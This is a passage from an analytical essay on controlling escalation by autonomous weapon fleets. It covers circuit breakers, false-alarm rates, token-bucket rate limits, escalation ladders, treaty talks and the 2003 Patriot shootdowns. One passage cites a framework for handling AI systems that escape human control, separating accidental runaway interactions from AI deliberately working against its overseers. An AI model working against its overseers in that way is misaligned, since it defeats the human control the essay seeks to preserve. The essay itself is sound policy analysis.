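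Suppose A and B both comply with every row. Each boat has a tested switch and a trained operator, and its commander has set limits of time and area. The operator of the faulty boat notices the mistake after only six seconds and switches the boat off. The other 99 boats keep returning B's fire. A's commander could deactivate the whole fleet, but none of the texts requires him to. If he did, his boats could not shoot down incoming munitions and B could keep attacking, so he may reasonably leave them on.

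A pause therefore needs a setting between on and off, in which the boats can still detect and shoot down incoming munitions but not attack. It also needs a rule for switching them to that setting. A's limit of 20 munitions a minute would work if every boat then immediately stopped attacking and waited for an officer's approval. This rule specifies what triggers the pause, how quickly the boats must stop attacking and who decides what happens next, and A could test it in a simulator.

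The pause would still be one-sided. A mutual pause would require B to accept a matching rule and have some way of learning that A had stopped. None of the five texts provides for either. The law on truces is much older, but it governs agreements between opposing forces and does not specify what a weapon must do.

### The review conference in Geneva

The elements went to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of the 21st. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the pro-treaty coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Governments instead gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028, as Anews reports, and the group's recommendation on legal form is due in 2028.

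The conference settled on the verb "develop" as a compromise because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a mandate that most others want.

Russia had welcomed the expert group's report in September, but its delegate saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. At the conference, Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

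The United States also opposed binding rules. Mako and Al-Thani recount that its delegation rejected the term "human control" at the group's March session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United States maintains that existing law already requires human judgment, that responsibility stays with people, and that fixed standards would hamper a force whose adversaries follow none. The last point is a strong objection to a limit that binds only one side. A treaty could overcome this objection only if each side could check the other's compliance.

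Support for a treaty is much wider than the mandate suggests. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention, and over 95 in favour of a treaty at the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations. The coalition has named the Assembly as a possible forum if talks under the convention stay blocked. Negotiations there could avoid the consensus rule, but a treaty that Russia and the United States declined to join would not bind their fleets.

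The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and urged states to negotiate a binding instrument, Anews reports. The ICRC had judged the draft sufficient to begin negotiations in its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It also wanted any treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. These rules would better protect civilians, but neither would stop the exchange in the strait, where the boats carry no crew and every target is a warship.

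## Choosing what should trigger a pause

### The escalation metric

A stock exchange can tie its circuit breaker to share prices, but no single number rises whenever fighting escalates out of control. Brown, Gould and Hamilton therefore base their proposed treaty circuit breaker on a composite "escalation metric". In their Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article, they suggest combining the increase in the number of combatants, the expansion of battlefronts and the diversity of weapons in use. If the metric rose too quickly, it would trip the breaker on all sides.

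Target acquisition would continue along with surveillance during the pause, so commanders would come out of it with a better list of targets. Designers would struggle to prevent this because the same radar serves both purposes.

The three authors do not specify weights, a threshold or a length for the pause. They suggest that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office test the idea in simulations. A simple version might average the growth of the three measures over an hour. Suppose a clash begins with 200 boats, one front and one type of weapon, then draws in 100 aircraft, a second front and two more types of weapon. The measures have grown by 50, 100 and 200 percent, and their average of about 117 percent would exceed any sensible threshold.

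In the strait, however, the same metric would stay at zero, because no new boats join, the fighting stays on one front, and every boat fires the same munition. The number of combatants even falls as boats sink. Both fleets could use up all 800 munitions in twenty seconds while the metric showed a shrinking conflict. The three suggested measures describe how a war spreads over hours or days, so a breaker for machine-speed fighting would need a faster measure.

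Brown, Gould and Hamilton concede that an aggressor could stay below the threshold. In the strait, for example, B might occupy an islet with boats that were already nearby. The three propose letting defenders respond in proportion and making the metric register subtler aggression. But each sign added to the metric is another way for harmless events to raise it, a drawback they do not discuss.

The Soviet Union learned this from Project RYaN, which from 1981 to 1989 looked for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) grouped the signs under headings such as politics, the military and civil defence. There were eventually 292 signs, some as minor as activity in the White House parking lot, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War* by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer. A Soviet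 computer model used more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to a US report cited in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*.

The defector Oleg Gordievsky said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, and that the reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer reproduced several of the warning signs, including large troop flights and a new format for nuclear orders. Schaefer and colleagues describe how, in August 1984, a senior KGB officer complained to his East German counterpart of "the problem of not getting deceived".

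RYaN relied on people's reports about an enemy's intentions, and a count of boats or fronts would be harder to inflate. But a metric that tried to detect subtle aggression would depend more on judging intentions, as RYaN did, because a patrol, an exercise and the start of a seizure can look much alike. Nobody could check such a metric properly either. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that nobody knows what data to use to train a system to warn of a surprise attack, or how to measure whether its warnings are any good.

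### Five simpler triggers

A breaker can also respond to one measurement at a time. The table compares five candidates for A's fleet, with B as the enemy.

| Trigger | Who can measure it | Would both sides get the same value? | How B could set it off | How B could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots exchanged per minute | Each side exactly for its own shots, roughly for the other's | Approximately | Send cheap drones for A to shoot at | Attack slowly |
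| Unexplained losses | Only the owner | No | Sink or disable boats covertly | Attack openly, so that A can explain its losses |
| Behaviour outside tested conditions | Only the owner | No | Create conditions A has not tested | Keep to familiar tactics |
| Loss of contact | The owner; a jammer can guess | No | Jam the radio link | Leave the link alone |
| Crossing a boundary | Both, if they agree on the line | Nearly | Send a boat across, or falsify navigation signals | Fire from its own side |

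*Shots exchanged per minute* is the most direct measure of a runaway exchange. Each launcher can record when it fires, so A's count of its own shots does not depend on radar or on B's honesty. B could still trip the breaker by sending twenty cheap drones for A's boats to shoot down. Excluding shots at incoming munitions from the count would help, if the boats can tell a munition from a decoy.

B gains only a limited advantage by avoiding this trigger, because it has to attack slowly enough to give A's officers time for a review. If A's breaker trips at 20 munitions a minute, B might attack just slowly enough for A's boats to fire 19 a minute in reply. After ten minutes A has fired 190 of its 400 munitions, and its officers have finished their review. B may still win, but only at a pace that people can follow. Limiting the pace this way seems a better answer to an aggressor who stays below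 the threshold than adding subtler signs to the metric. A can set the threshold by dividing the munitions it is prepared to fire by the length of the review. Two hundred munitions over ten minutes gives 20 a minute.

*Unexplained losses* could be a sign of a covert attack, or of boats sinking each other by mistake. A pause may be the wrong response to an attack, because it would reward B for sinking boats covertly. The trigger is also a poor basis for a mutual breaker. A would have to tell B what it had lost, which would show B where A was weak, and B could not know whether A had invented the losses to force a pause.

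The case for pausing on *behaviour outside tested conditions* is that automated systems often fail there. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of weapons that use AI for targeting. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that such failures affect both rule-based systems and those that learn from data. A's software could compare the weather, the vessels nearby and its own pattern of fire with the range covered in tests.

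He also expects enemies to do creative things that no test covered, so in a war this trigger might trip almost immediately and keep tripping. That would matter less on a peacetime patrol. A cannot have tested its boats against B's actual software, so it could reasonably treat any exchange with B's fleet as untested and pause early.

*Loss of contact* is easy to detect. Headquarters sends a short signal every second, and a boat that misses several in a row registers the link as lost. The trigger addresses a real danger. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that autonomous military systems may act where they have no communications and faster than a commander can intervene. But if losing contact triggers a pause, jamming the link becomes B's simplest way to disarm A's fleet.

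Gruetzemacher's framework for dealing with AI systems that escape human control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), recommends that circuit breakers fail safe, so that the system disconnects by default if the breaker itself is compromised. That works for a data centre, but a boat that switches off beside an enemy is not safe. A safer default for a boat without a communications link would be to fall back on defensive fire and withdraw.

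*Crossing a boundary* is the trigger the two sides could most easily share, because both can measure a position. The rule would need careful wording so that a crossing makes the boats on both sides hold their attacks instead of retaliating. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which border drones answer one boundary violation with a counterattack that crosses a deeper boundary, which provokes another counterattack, and so on. Because A and B dispute the strait, they would first have to agree on a line for this purpose without settling who owns the water. Even then, the trigger would not pause two fleets that fire across the line.

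For a breaker inside A's own fleet, A's launch count looks like the best trigger, because A can measure it exactly and B cannot evade it without slowing down. A mutual breaker would have to rely on boundaries and approximate counts of fire, since only the owner can verify the other three triggers.

### How often a breaker would trip by mistake

A trigger also has to be right nearly all the time, because checks are frequent and runaway exchanges, one hopes, are rare. Suppose A's breaker checks the strait once a minute and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm. Suppose too that one real runaway exchange occurs in five years, and that the breaker has a 99 percent chance of detecting it. Five years contain 2,628,000 minutes, so the expected number of false pauses is

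2,628,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 263.

The fleet therefore pauses falsely about 263 times for each real event, or roughly once a week. The chance that any given pause has a real cause is 0.99 in 263.8, or less than 0.4 percent. Better detection would hardly change this, because even a detector that caught every real event would add only 0.01 true alarms per real event. For half of all pauses to be real, A's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2.65 million checks.

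All these inputs are assumptions, and checking only once a minute is a generous one. The doubling exchange is over in twenty seconds, so a check that infrequent could miss it entirely. Checking every two seconds with the same error rate would produce nearly 7,900 false alarms in five years, or more than four a day. There would probably be fewer separate pauses than that, since a sensor fault usually spoils many consecutive checks.

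In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused the US missile warning system to give a false warning of an attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated in *Report on Recent False Alerts* and found 147 false alarms in 18 months, nearly two a week, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Those ICBM false alarms?*. Only four led to preliminary action to protect US nuclear forces. People had time to dismiss most of these alarms before anyone acted, but an automatic breaker connected to the same signals would have paused 147 times.

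The harm from false pauses depends partly on how long they last and whether B can predict them. If each of A's 263 false pauses lasted ten minutes, the fleet would be unable to attack for about 44 hours in five years, or 0.1 percent of the time. That might be tolerable if B could not predict the pauses, though each kind of error does other harm. Officers who had seen 262 false pauses might lift the next one without checking whether it was justified. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts that the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained of "complacency" about such alerts after a false warning in 1979.

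### Requiring two triggers

That 1979 scare ended when a second source of information, US radar sites, showed no missiles. A technician had put a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and the false attack appeared across the nuclear command network. In June 1980, too, commanders suspended their alert measures because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. By then an airborne command post had taxied into position for take-off.

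A could build the same check into its breaker by requiring two triggers to trip together, such as its own launch count and a separate sensor that detects explosions. If each gives a false alarm in one check in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will give one together in one check in 100 million. A would then expect 0.026 false pauses in five years, or about one every 190 years. Detection would fall from 99 to about 98 percent, because the breaker won't trip if either trigger misses the exchange.

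With three triggers and a rule that any two suffice, detection rises to 99.97 percent and A expects one false pause in about 63 years. But all of these gains depend on independence. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate of the first trigger and *c* the chance that the second is also wrong when the first is. The breaker then trips falsely at a rate of

*f* × *c*.

If the errors are independent, *c* is 1 in 10,000. If just one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that also sets off the second trigger, *c* is 1 in 100, and A should expect 2.6 false pauses in five years. That is a hundredth as many as with a single trigger, but a hundred times as many as if the errors were independent.

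In 1986 the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They examined a method in which separate programmers write the same program and the majority answer wins. According to Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded systems, they ran 27 such programs through a million tests each. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99 percent confidence level. Shape of Code (2026) reports that later researchers replicated the result, with varying rates of shared failure, and raises the possibility that the common specification contributed to the shared failures.

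That experiment tested one problem, so its failure rates do not apply to boats. The causes it points to probably still apply, because one navy would write the requirements for both of A's triggers and test them in the same simulator. A storm or a faulty update could also affect both triggers. Triggers that measure different physical quantities should share fewer errors than two programs reading the same radar.

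A could not easily prove that it had succeeded. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. In the strait, for example, at one check a minute, A would wait 190 years on average to see a single false pause. A simulator could run the checks much faster, but it would contain only the shared causes its designers had thought of.

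Requiring two triggers also delays the pause. In the doubling exchange, the launch count trips after eight seconds. If the second trigger took a little over eight more seconds to confirm it, A would have fired 341 of its 400 munitions before the pause began. A better arrangement is to let the launch count stop attacks at once and use the second trigger to decide whether the pause continues. Most false pauses would then last seconds instead of minutes, but a machine instead of an officer would end the unconfirmed pauses and release the boats.

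### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Making the two triggers independent helps little against an enemy who knows the design. B can trip both on purpose, or defeat a breaker that needs both by blocking one. Gruetzemacher's framework separates accidents from deliberate opposition. He would use automatic circuit breakers when people lose control of AI by accident, and a series of escalating measures, each authorized by officials, when an AI system is deliberately working against them. In this kind of accident, he explains, systems react to each other too fast, and breaking the connection between them stops it. An adversary, however, adapts to whatever is used to stop it. He accepts that the two categories overlap.

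He writes about rogue AI, but his reasoning applies fairly well to the strait. After an accidental shot, if B's boats only return fire, A's pause alone is enough to break the connection. If B planned the attack, it may have opened with decoys to trigger the pause.

A's breaker cannot distinguish these cases, because the volleys run one, two, four, eight in both. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that when a machine does something surprising, people may not know whether the other country intended it. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that misreading such an error as deliberate can escalate a conflict. An accident can also become an attack halfway through, if B's commander finds his boats in an exchange he did not want and decides to win it. The distinction between accident and attack is useful for deciding what a breaker is for, but it cannot serve as the trigger, because nobody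 will know within eight seconds which one is happening.

A therefore has to choose a setting before it knows whether B is attacking deliberately. On a peacetime patrol, when a faulty boat is more likely than an invasion, a low threshold makes sense. Once a commander has concluded that the attack is deliberate, he could raise the threshold for the boats under attack. Switching off every breaker for the rest of the war would go too far, because states still manage escalation while they fight. Scharre gives the example of Russia, which has carefully calibrated its actions towards NATO during its war in Ukraine.

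The choice of trigger should also depend on the scale of the pause. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuited to the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power grids, because a false alarm would do so much damage. By the same reasoning, A could require one trigger to pause a handful of boats and two to pause the whole fleet.

If the breaker is A's own, A can also keep the threshold secret and change it occasionally, which makes it harder for B to stay just below the threshold or trip the breaker deliberately. A treaty would have to state the threshold, so B could plan around it, and each side might fire early as the count approached the limit, which is the magnet effect again.

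## Limiting how fast and how far machines may escalate

A rate limit applies to every shot all the time, so it can't give a false alarm, whereas a trigger has to detect a runaway exchange and will sometimes be wrong.

### The token bucket

The usual way to build such a limit comes from computer networks, where operators use it to cap how much data a customer may send. It works like a bucket that holds at most *b* permissions, called tokens, and gains new ones at a steady rate *r* until it is full. Each shot uses one token, and a weapon may not fire when the bucket is empty.

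In any period of *t* minutes, a force can use only the permissions it had at the start (at most *b*) and those that arrived later (at most *rt*). It can therefore fire no more than

*b* + *rt*

times. Aboul-Magd, in *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging*, gives the same bound for network traffic over any interval. Since a full bucket gains nothing, a quiet month does not leave the fleet with a large stock of unused permissions.

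Suppose A's whole fleet shares six permissions to fire and gains one more every five minutes. During the ten-minute review, it can fire at most 6 + 2 = 8 of its 400 munitions, whatever B does. Unlike the selling program's limit in the 2010 crash, this limit does not rise with activity.

A larger *b* lets more boats reply at once when a clash begins, while *r* sets the pace of the fighting after that. Neither limits the total number of munitions fired for long. At one permission every five minutes, A's fleet could still fire all 400 in about 33 hours.

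Designers must also decide what a boat does when it is due to fire and the bucket is empty. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on networks, gives three options for excess data: delay it, drop it, or send it marked as over the limit. For weapons, delay is dangerous. In the doubling exchange, A's boats fire one munition, then four, then use their last permission on one more shot eight seconds after the first. B's boats answer that shot with two more. If A's boats drop the replies they can't make, the exchange ends after 18 shots in total. If they save those replies, one boat fires when the next permission arrives at five minutes, and B's boats start answering again. A's boats should drop the reply or pass it to an officer as a request.

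A second bucket can limit the opening burst. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes pairing a small bucket, which controls the peak rate, with a larger one that controls the average. Suppose every shot by A also needs a permission from this small bucket, which holds two permissions and gains one every ten seconds. In the doubling exchange, A's boats would then fire twice and B's four times. But the same limit would apply in a real attack, so A's fleet could reply with only two munitions in the first eight seconds.

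### One limit for a hundred boats

If boats share a bucket, each must check a shared count before it fires. Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007), in *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, describe the same difficulty for a company that wants to limit one service to 100 megabits per second across ten data centres. If each centre enforces the full limit, the total can reach 1,000 megabits per second. If each gets a tenth, the total stays within the limit, but a busy centre runs short while others leave their shares unused.

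Separate limits add up in the strait too: even the smallest possible bucket, one permission per boat, still allows 100 shots at once.

Raghavan and colleagues considered a shared bucket in which every site keeps its own copy and subtracts what the others report using. This design was very sensitive to old reports, and they judged it impractical for large or unreliable networks, so they built two better ones. One matches the average rate of a single limiter but does not limit bursts, which makes it a poor model for weapons. The other stayed close to the overall limit with as many as 490 sites. Both coped with some lost and late messages, but it would be much harder to cope with an enemy who jams every link just before attacking. Even on a healthy network, one site can't learn what another has used until a message arrives.

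Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove a related result for AI agents that spend from a shared budget. In the strait, two boats might lose contact with each other when only one permission to fire remains. Neither boat's software can tell whether the other has used it. If both boats are allowed to fire, the fleet may exceed its limit, and if neither is, the permission is useless. A boat that is cut off can safely use a permission only if headquarters gave it to that boat alone before contact was lost.

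Database designers have a workable version of this. In an example from *Just-Right Consistency* (2018), each pharmacy and hospital in a health system holds its own share of the budget. A pharmacy can donate part of its share to another without consulting the others, because the total stays the same. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) applies the rule strictly, so an action fails if the local share has run out, even if other holders have plenty. Like the pharmacies, one of A's boats could pass its permission to a neighbour over any short-range link that still works.

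The table compares four ways for A to keep its count.

| Arrangement | Most shots in ten minutes, links working | Most shots, links jammed throughout | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central count; boats hold fire if they lose contact | 8 | 0 | B can stop all attacks by jamming |
| Central count; boats rely on the last balance they received if they lose contact | 8 | 400 | Jamming removes the limit |
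| One permission per boat, with no refills | 100 | 100 | The limit is loose |
| Six permissions issued to six boats, with refills by radio | 8 | 6 | The other 94 boats cannot attack on their own |

The second arrangement fails completely because each cut-off boat would still have six permissions on record but carries only four munitions, so it could fire them all. For a peacetime patrol, issuing six permissions to six boats looks best. Jamming then prevents A from firing some shots but never lets its fleet exceed the limit.

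That arrangement can fail when a reply is lost, as Zhu and Wang illustrate with a budget of two payments. One worker makes its payment. Another sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes the request failed and gives the money to the first worker, which spends it. Then the delayed payment goes through, making three. A silent boat poses the same problem, because it may have sunk, may have already fired or may be about to fire. If headquarters gives that boat's permission to another after a few minutes of silence, the fleet can exceed its limit.

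Their solution counts an uncertain action as spent until trustworthy evidence shows otherwise. They tested it with model checking and simulated crashes on small systems. The guarantee assumes that every action passes through a gateway that enforces the limit, and that the enforcing components have not been compromised. A would need a lock on every launcher, and the guarantee would not cover a boat whose lock B had hacked.

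Permissions issued in advance are also hard to take back. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Horowitz and Scharre warn that leaders might agree to stop fighting and then be unable to recall autonomous systems that have no communications link. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which the two sides fought because news of the treaty ending the War of 1812 had not yet reached them. A could make each permission expire after, say, 30 minutes. But headquarters would not know whether a boat that was out of contact had fired before then, so it would still have to count the permission as used.

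### A ladder of permissions

A rate limit counts shots but ignores what they hit. Eight munitions fired at a crewed destroyer would probably do more to start a war than a hundred fired at uncrewed boats. A force therefore also needs escalation thresholds, steps that its machines may not take without human approval. Arranged from the least to the most dangerous, they form a ladder. A's might look like this:

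| Rung | Target | Place | Weapon | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incoming munitions | Close to A's boats | Short-range guns | Nobody, once the patrol begins |
| 2 | Uncrewed boats that have fired | The strait | Boats' munitions, within the fleet's rate limit | Nobody, once the patrol begins |
| 3 | Other armed uncrewed boats | The strait | Boats' munitions | The fleet commander |
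| 4 | Crewed warships | The strait | Boats' munitions | The regional commander |
| 5 | Radars and missile launchers ashore | B's territory | Long-range missiles | The government |

A boat could move down the ladder by itself, for example when it loses contact, but only a person could move it up. If A's first boat fired at a crewed ship by mistake, this rule would stop the other 99 boats from joining in, though it would not undo the first shot.

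Such a ladder is useful because, as CNAS points out, a human crew can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while a machine follows its program even after the rules have stopped making sense. The ladder turns part of that instruction into conditions a boat can check. It can't cover every situation, because commanders won't foresee them all. Horowitz and Scharre also point out that a machine can escalate a crisis without firing, for example by crossing into another state's territory, so the ladder should restrict movement as well.

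They suggest that states could keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. But governments may fear that staying out of disputed waters would weaken their claims to them. State A can avoid this problem by programming the boundary into its own systems without announcing it, but then the boundary won't reassure State B.

The ladder is only as reliable as the boats' target recognition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives a reason for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Other objects become military only through their use or purpose, and a stored target profile captures that context poorly. On A's ladder, such an object, for example a fishing boat carrying ammunition, should need an officer's approval wherever it appears.

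### Limits in law and current practice

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants to limit the duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's operation, including the number of engagements, as the UN experts' December draft did. The ICRC's reasons have more to do with the law than with escalation. A commander can't know exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when, and so must judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful. The larger the area and the longer the operation, the more likely it is that something will change and make that judgment wrong. The ICRC doesn't recommend specific numerical limits, and limits that protect civilians might be too high to prevent a flash war between uncrewed boats.

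Some older treaties come closer to usable limits. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other things, it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must be able to detect and engage a single target object, and must have electronic means of destroying and deactivating itself. Together, the first two conditions cap how many targets one munition can engage automatically, but not how many munitions a force may launch. In 1907, states agreed that automatic contact mines at sea should become harmless when the user loses control of them. A permission that expires while a boat is out of contact serves much the same purpose.

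The ICRC describes limits on the targets, location and supervision of autonomous weapons already in use. Militaries typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time. Operators of close-in defences on ships and vehicles can cancel or suspend an attack. Magazine size is a cruder limit, and each of A's boats stops after four munitions because it carries no more. The ICRC warns that constraints on targets and places are loosening while militaries develop swarms. One operator would find it hardest to supervise every shot when the weapons are in a swarm.

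The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025, an earlier edition) considers weapons that act too fast for a user to intervene to prevent harm to civilians. If another weapon would allow the user to intervene, the law may require choosing it where feasible. By the same reasoning, a rate limit could make a weapon easier to use lawfully. But the ICRC does not accept that a technical feature alone satisfies the duty to take precautions.

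### Shooting second

Rung 2 of A's ladder lets the boats fire only at boats that have fired, which CNAS calls a "shoot-second posture". A country could announce that its autonomous ships will only return fire. If every country did the same, Horowitz and Scharre argue, the result could be stable, much as drivers avoid collisions by all keeping to the same side of the road. Outsiders could also watch how the ships behave, even though they can't inspect the code.

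Shooting second is not enough on its own, because it rules out only deliberate first shots. In the strait, both fleets already shoot second, and one mistaken shot still leads them to use up all 800 munitions.

What happens next depends on how strongly each side replies. Let *x* be the average number of shots A fires for each shot from B, and *y* the number B fires for each shot from A. The exchange dies out if

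*x* × *y* < 1.

In the doubling exchange, each side fires two shots for every one it receives, so the volleys quadruple with every full round. If A's boats answered only one shot in four while B's still fired two for one, the volleys would halve with every full round. A single mistaken shot by A would then lead, on average, to a total of two shots by A, including the mistaken one, and four by B. A can calm the exchange alone this way, but it needs a fairly good estimate of B's behaviour and must leave three quarters of B's shots unanswered. The token bucket requires no such estimate. Combining it with the shoot-second rule seems much safer than relying on either one.

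A country also has to want to follow the rule. CNAS gives the example of submarines in the First World War, which were effective at sinking ships but had to surface and expose themselves to follow the old rules on attacking merchant vessels, so navies abandoned the rules. In the strait, the temptation to break the rule depends on how well a surprise attack works. If B fired one munition at each of A's 100 boats and 70 hit, A would begin its reply with 30 boats against B's 100. With such an advantage to striking first, a declaration is unlikely to hold for long once either government expects a war.

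### A mass attack and the exception for point defense

Suppose B does open with 100 munitions, one for each of A's boats. A's fleet may fire eight times in ten minutes, so even if every shot sinks a boat, B keeps 92. The main objection to a rate limit is that *b* + *rt* caps both the damage A's machines can do by accident and the damage they can do to B's fleet when the attack is real. Changing *b* or *r* moves both caps together, so it can't remove that conflict.

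The limit should count only shots that no person has approved, which makes it less severe. When the permissions run out, an officer can still order as many attacks as he thinks necessary, so the limit delays A only by the time he needs to decide. He may not need the full ten-minute review, since a hundred munitions in the air are hard to blame on one faulty boat, but he will still need longer than the few seconds in which close-range munitions could arrive.

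The other exception, for point defense, covers those seconds. Point defense means shooting down munitions as they approach a ship, usually with fast-firing guns or small missiles. It should draw on a separate allowance because there isn't time to wait for an officer, and destroying an incoming munition does no damage to B's boats. Network engineers make a similar exception for phone calls. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes one set-up in which calls bypass the filter that limits less urgent traffic.

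How well this works depends on how many munitions A's guns can stop. If they stop 80 of B's 100 munitions, A still has 80 boats when the officer orders a reply. If they stop only 20, A may have 20 boats left. And if B fires all 400 munitions at once, guns that stop 80 percent still let 80 through. A force with weak defenses therefore can't safely accept a tight limit on its own attacks against a well-armed neighbour.

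The separate allowance for defensive fire should be large but limited. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were also defending against missiles, and an unlimited exception would remove the cap on that kind of mistake. A could restrict the exception to fast objects heading towards its boats, and use guns whose range is too short to reach B's boats. Short range would also make B's sensors less likely to mistake defensive fire for an attack, which would lead B's boats to fire back and escalate the exchange.

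*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* also explains why a filter at the receiving end of a network link may not relieve congestion. The filter can discard data, but the link stays full unless the sender slows down in response. Similarly, A's limit, like any one-sided pause, reduces B's fire only if B's boats are reacting to A's.

B could also use up the limit on purpose. Six decoys that A's boats mistake for attackers would empty the bucket, and one more every five minutes would keep it empty. Over an hour B would need at most 6 + 12 = 18 decoys, the same *b* + *rt* that limits A's fire. Cheap drones could also use up the point-defense allowance and the guns' ammunition. A could give each part of the strait its own bucket, so that decoys in one place would not stop the whole fleet from firing, but the total fire allowed would then be the sum of the separate limits. Keeping *b* and *r* secret, like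 a breaker's threshold, would help only until B had sent enough decoys to see when the firing stopped.

If officers can still reach the boats, an empty bucket only means that people must approve further attacks. B would gain more by sending decoys and jamming the radio at the same time. The cut-off boats would then have their guns and whatever attack permissions remained on board. On a peacetime patrol they should still withdraw, and A should accept losing ground to avoid starting a war by mistake. In wartime, a commander who expects jamming could issue more permissions before the boats leave port, but giving every boat four, one for each munition it carries, would remove the fleet's limit.

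## Getting human approval before machines resume

When a breaker trips or a fleet runs out of permissions, re-authorization makes the machines wait for a person to decide whether they may attack again. The US Army tried something similar with its Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after one of them shot down a British aircraft. Ten days after that shootdown, a Patriot shot down an American aircraft, and according to one insider, the way the pause ended caused the missile to fire.

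### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot air defense system shoots at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for fighting a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and mistaken identity is much more likely. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defense systems, urged caution about the automatic mode in 1992.

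The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the inquiry into the first loss. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an automatic radio query, which a friendly aircraft should answer with a code, but got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense.

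The inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just the threat known to exist in Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, and it lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

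*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. That makes the case more worrying for a designer, because stricter obedience would not have prevented the shootdown. A short compulsory delay might have, although a real missile would have got closer during it.

Air operations continued. "We cannot afford a pause," Major General Daniel Leaf of the US Air Force told CNN (PBS, 2003). Hawley recounts that commanders chose a partial pause for the Patriot batteries, which put their launchers on standby but could leave the rest of the system in automatic mode. The computer kept tracking and selecting targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before each shot.

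On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference caused the radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile searched for the ballistic missile, found one of the F/A-18s instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. On this account, the crews could by then only veto the launch, and they did not know they needed to.

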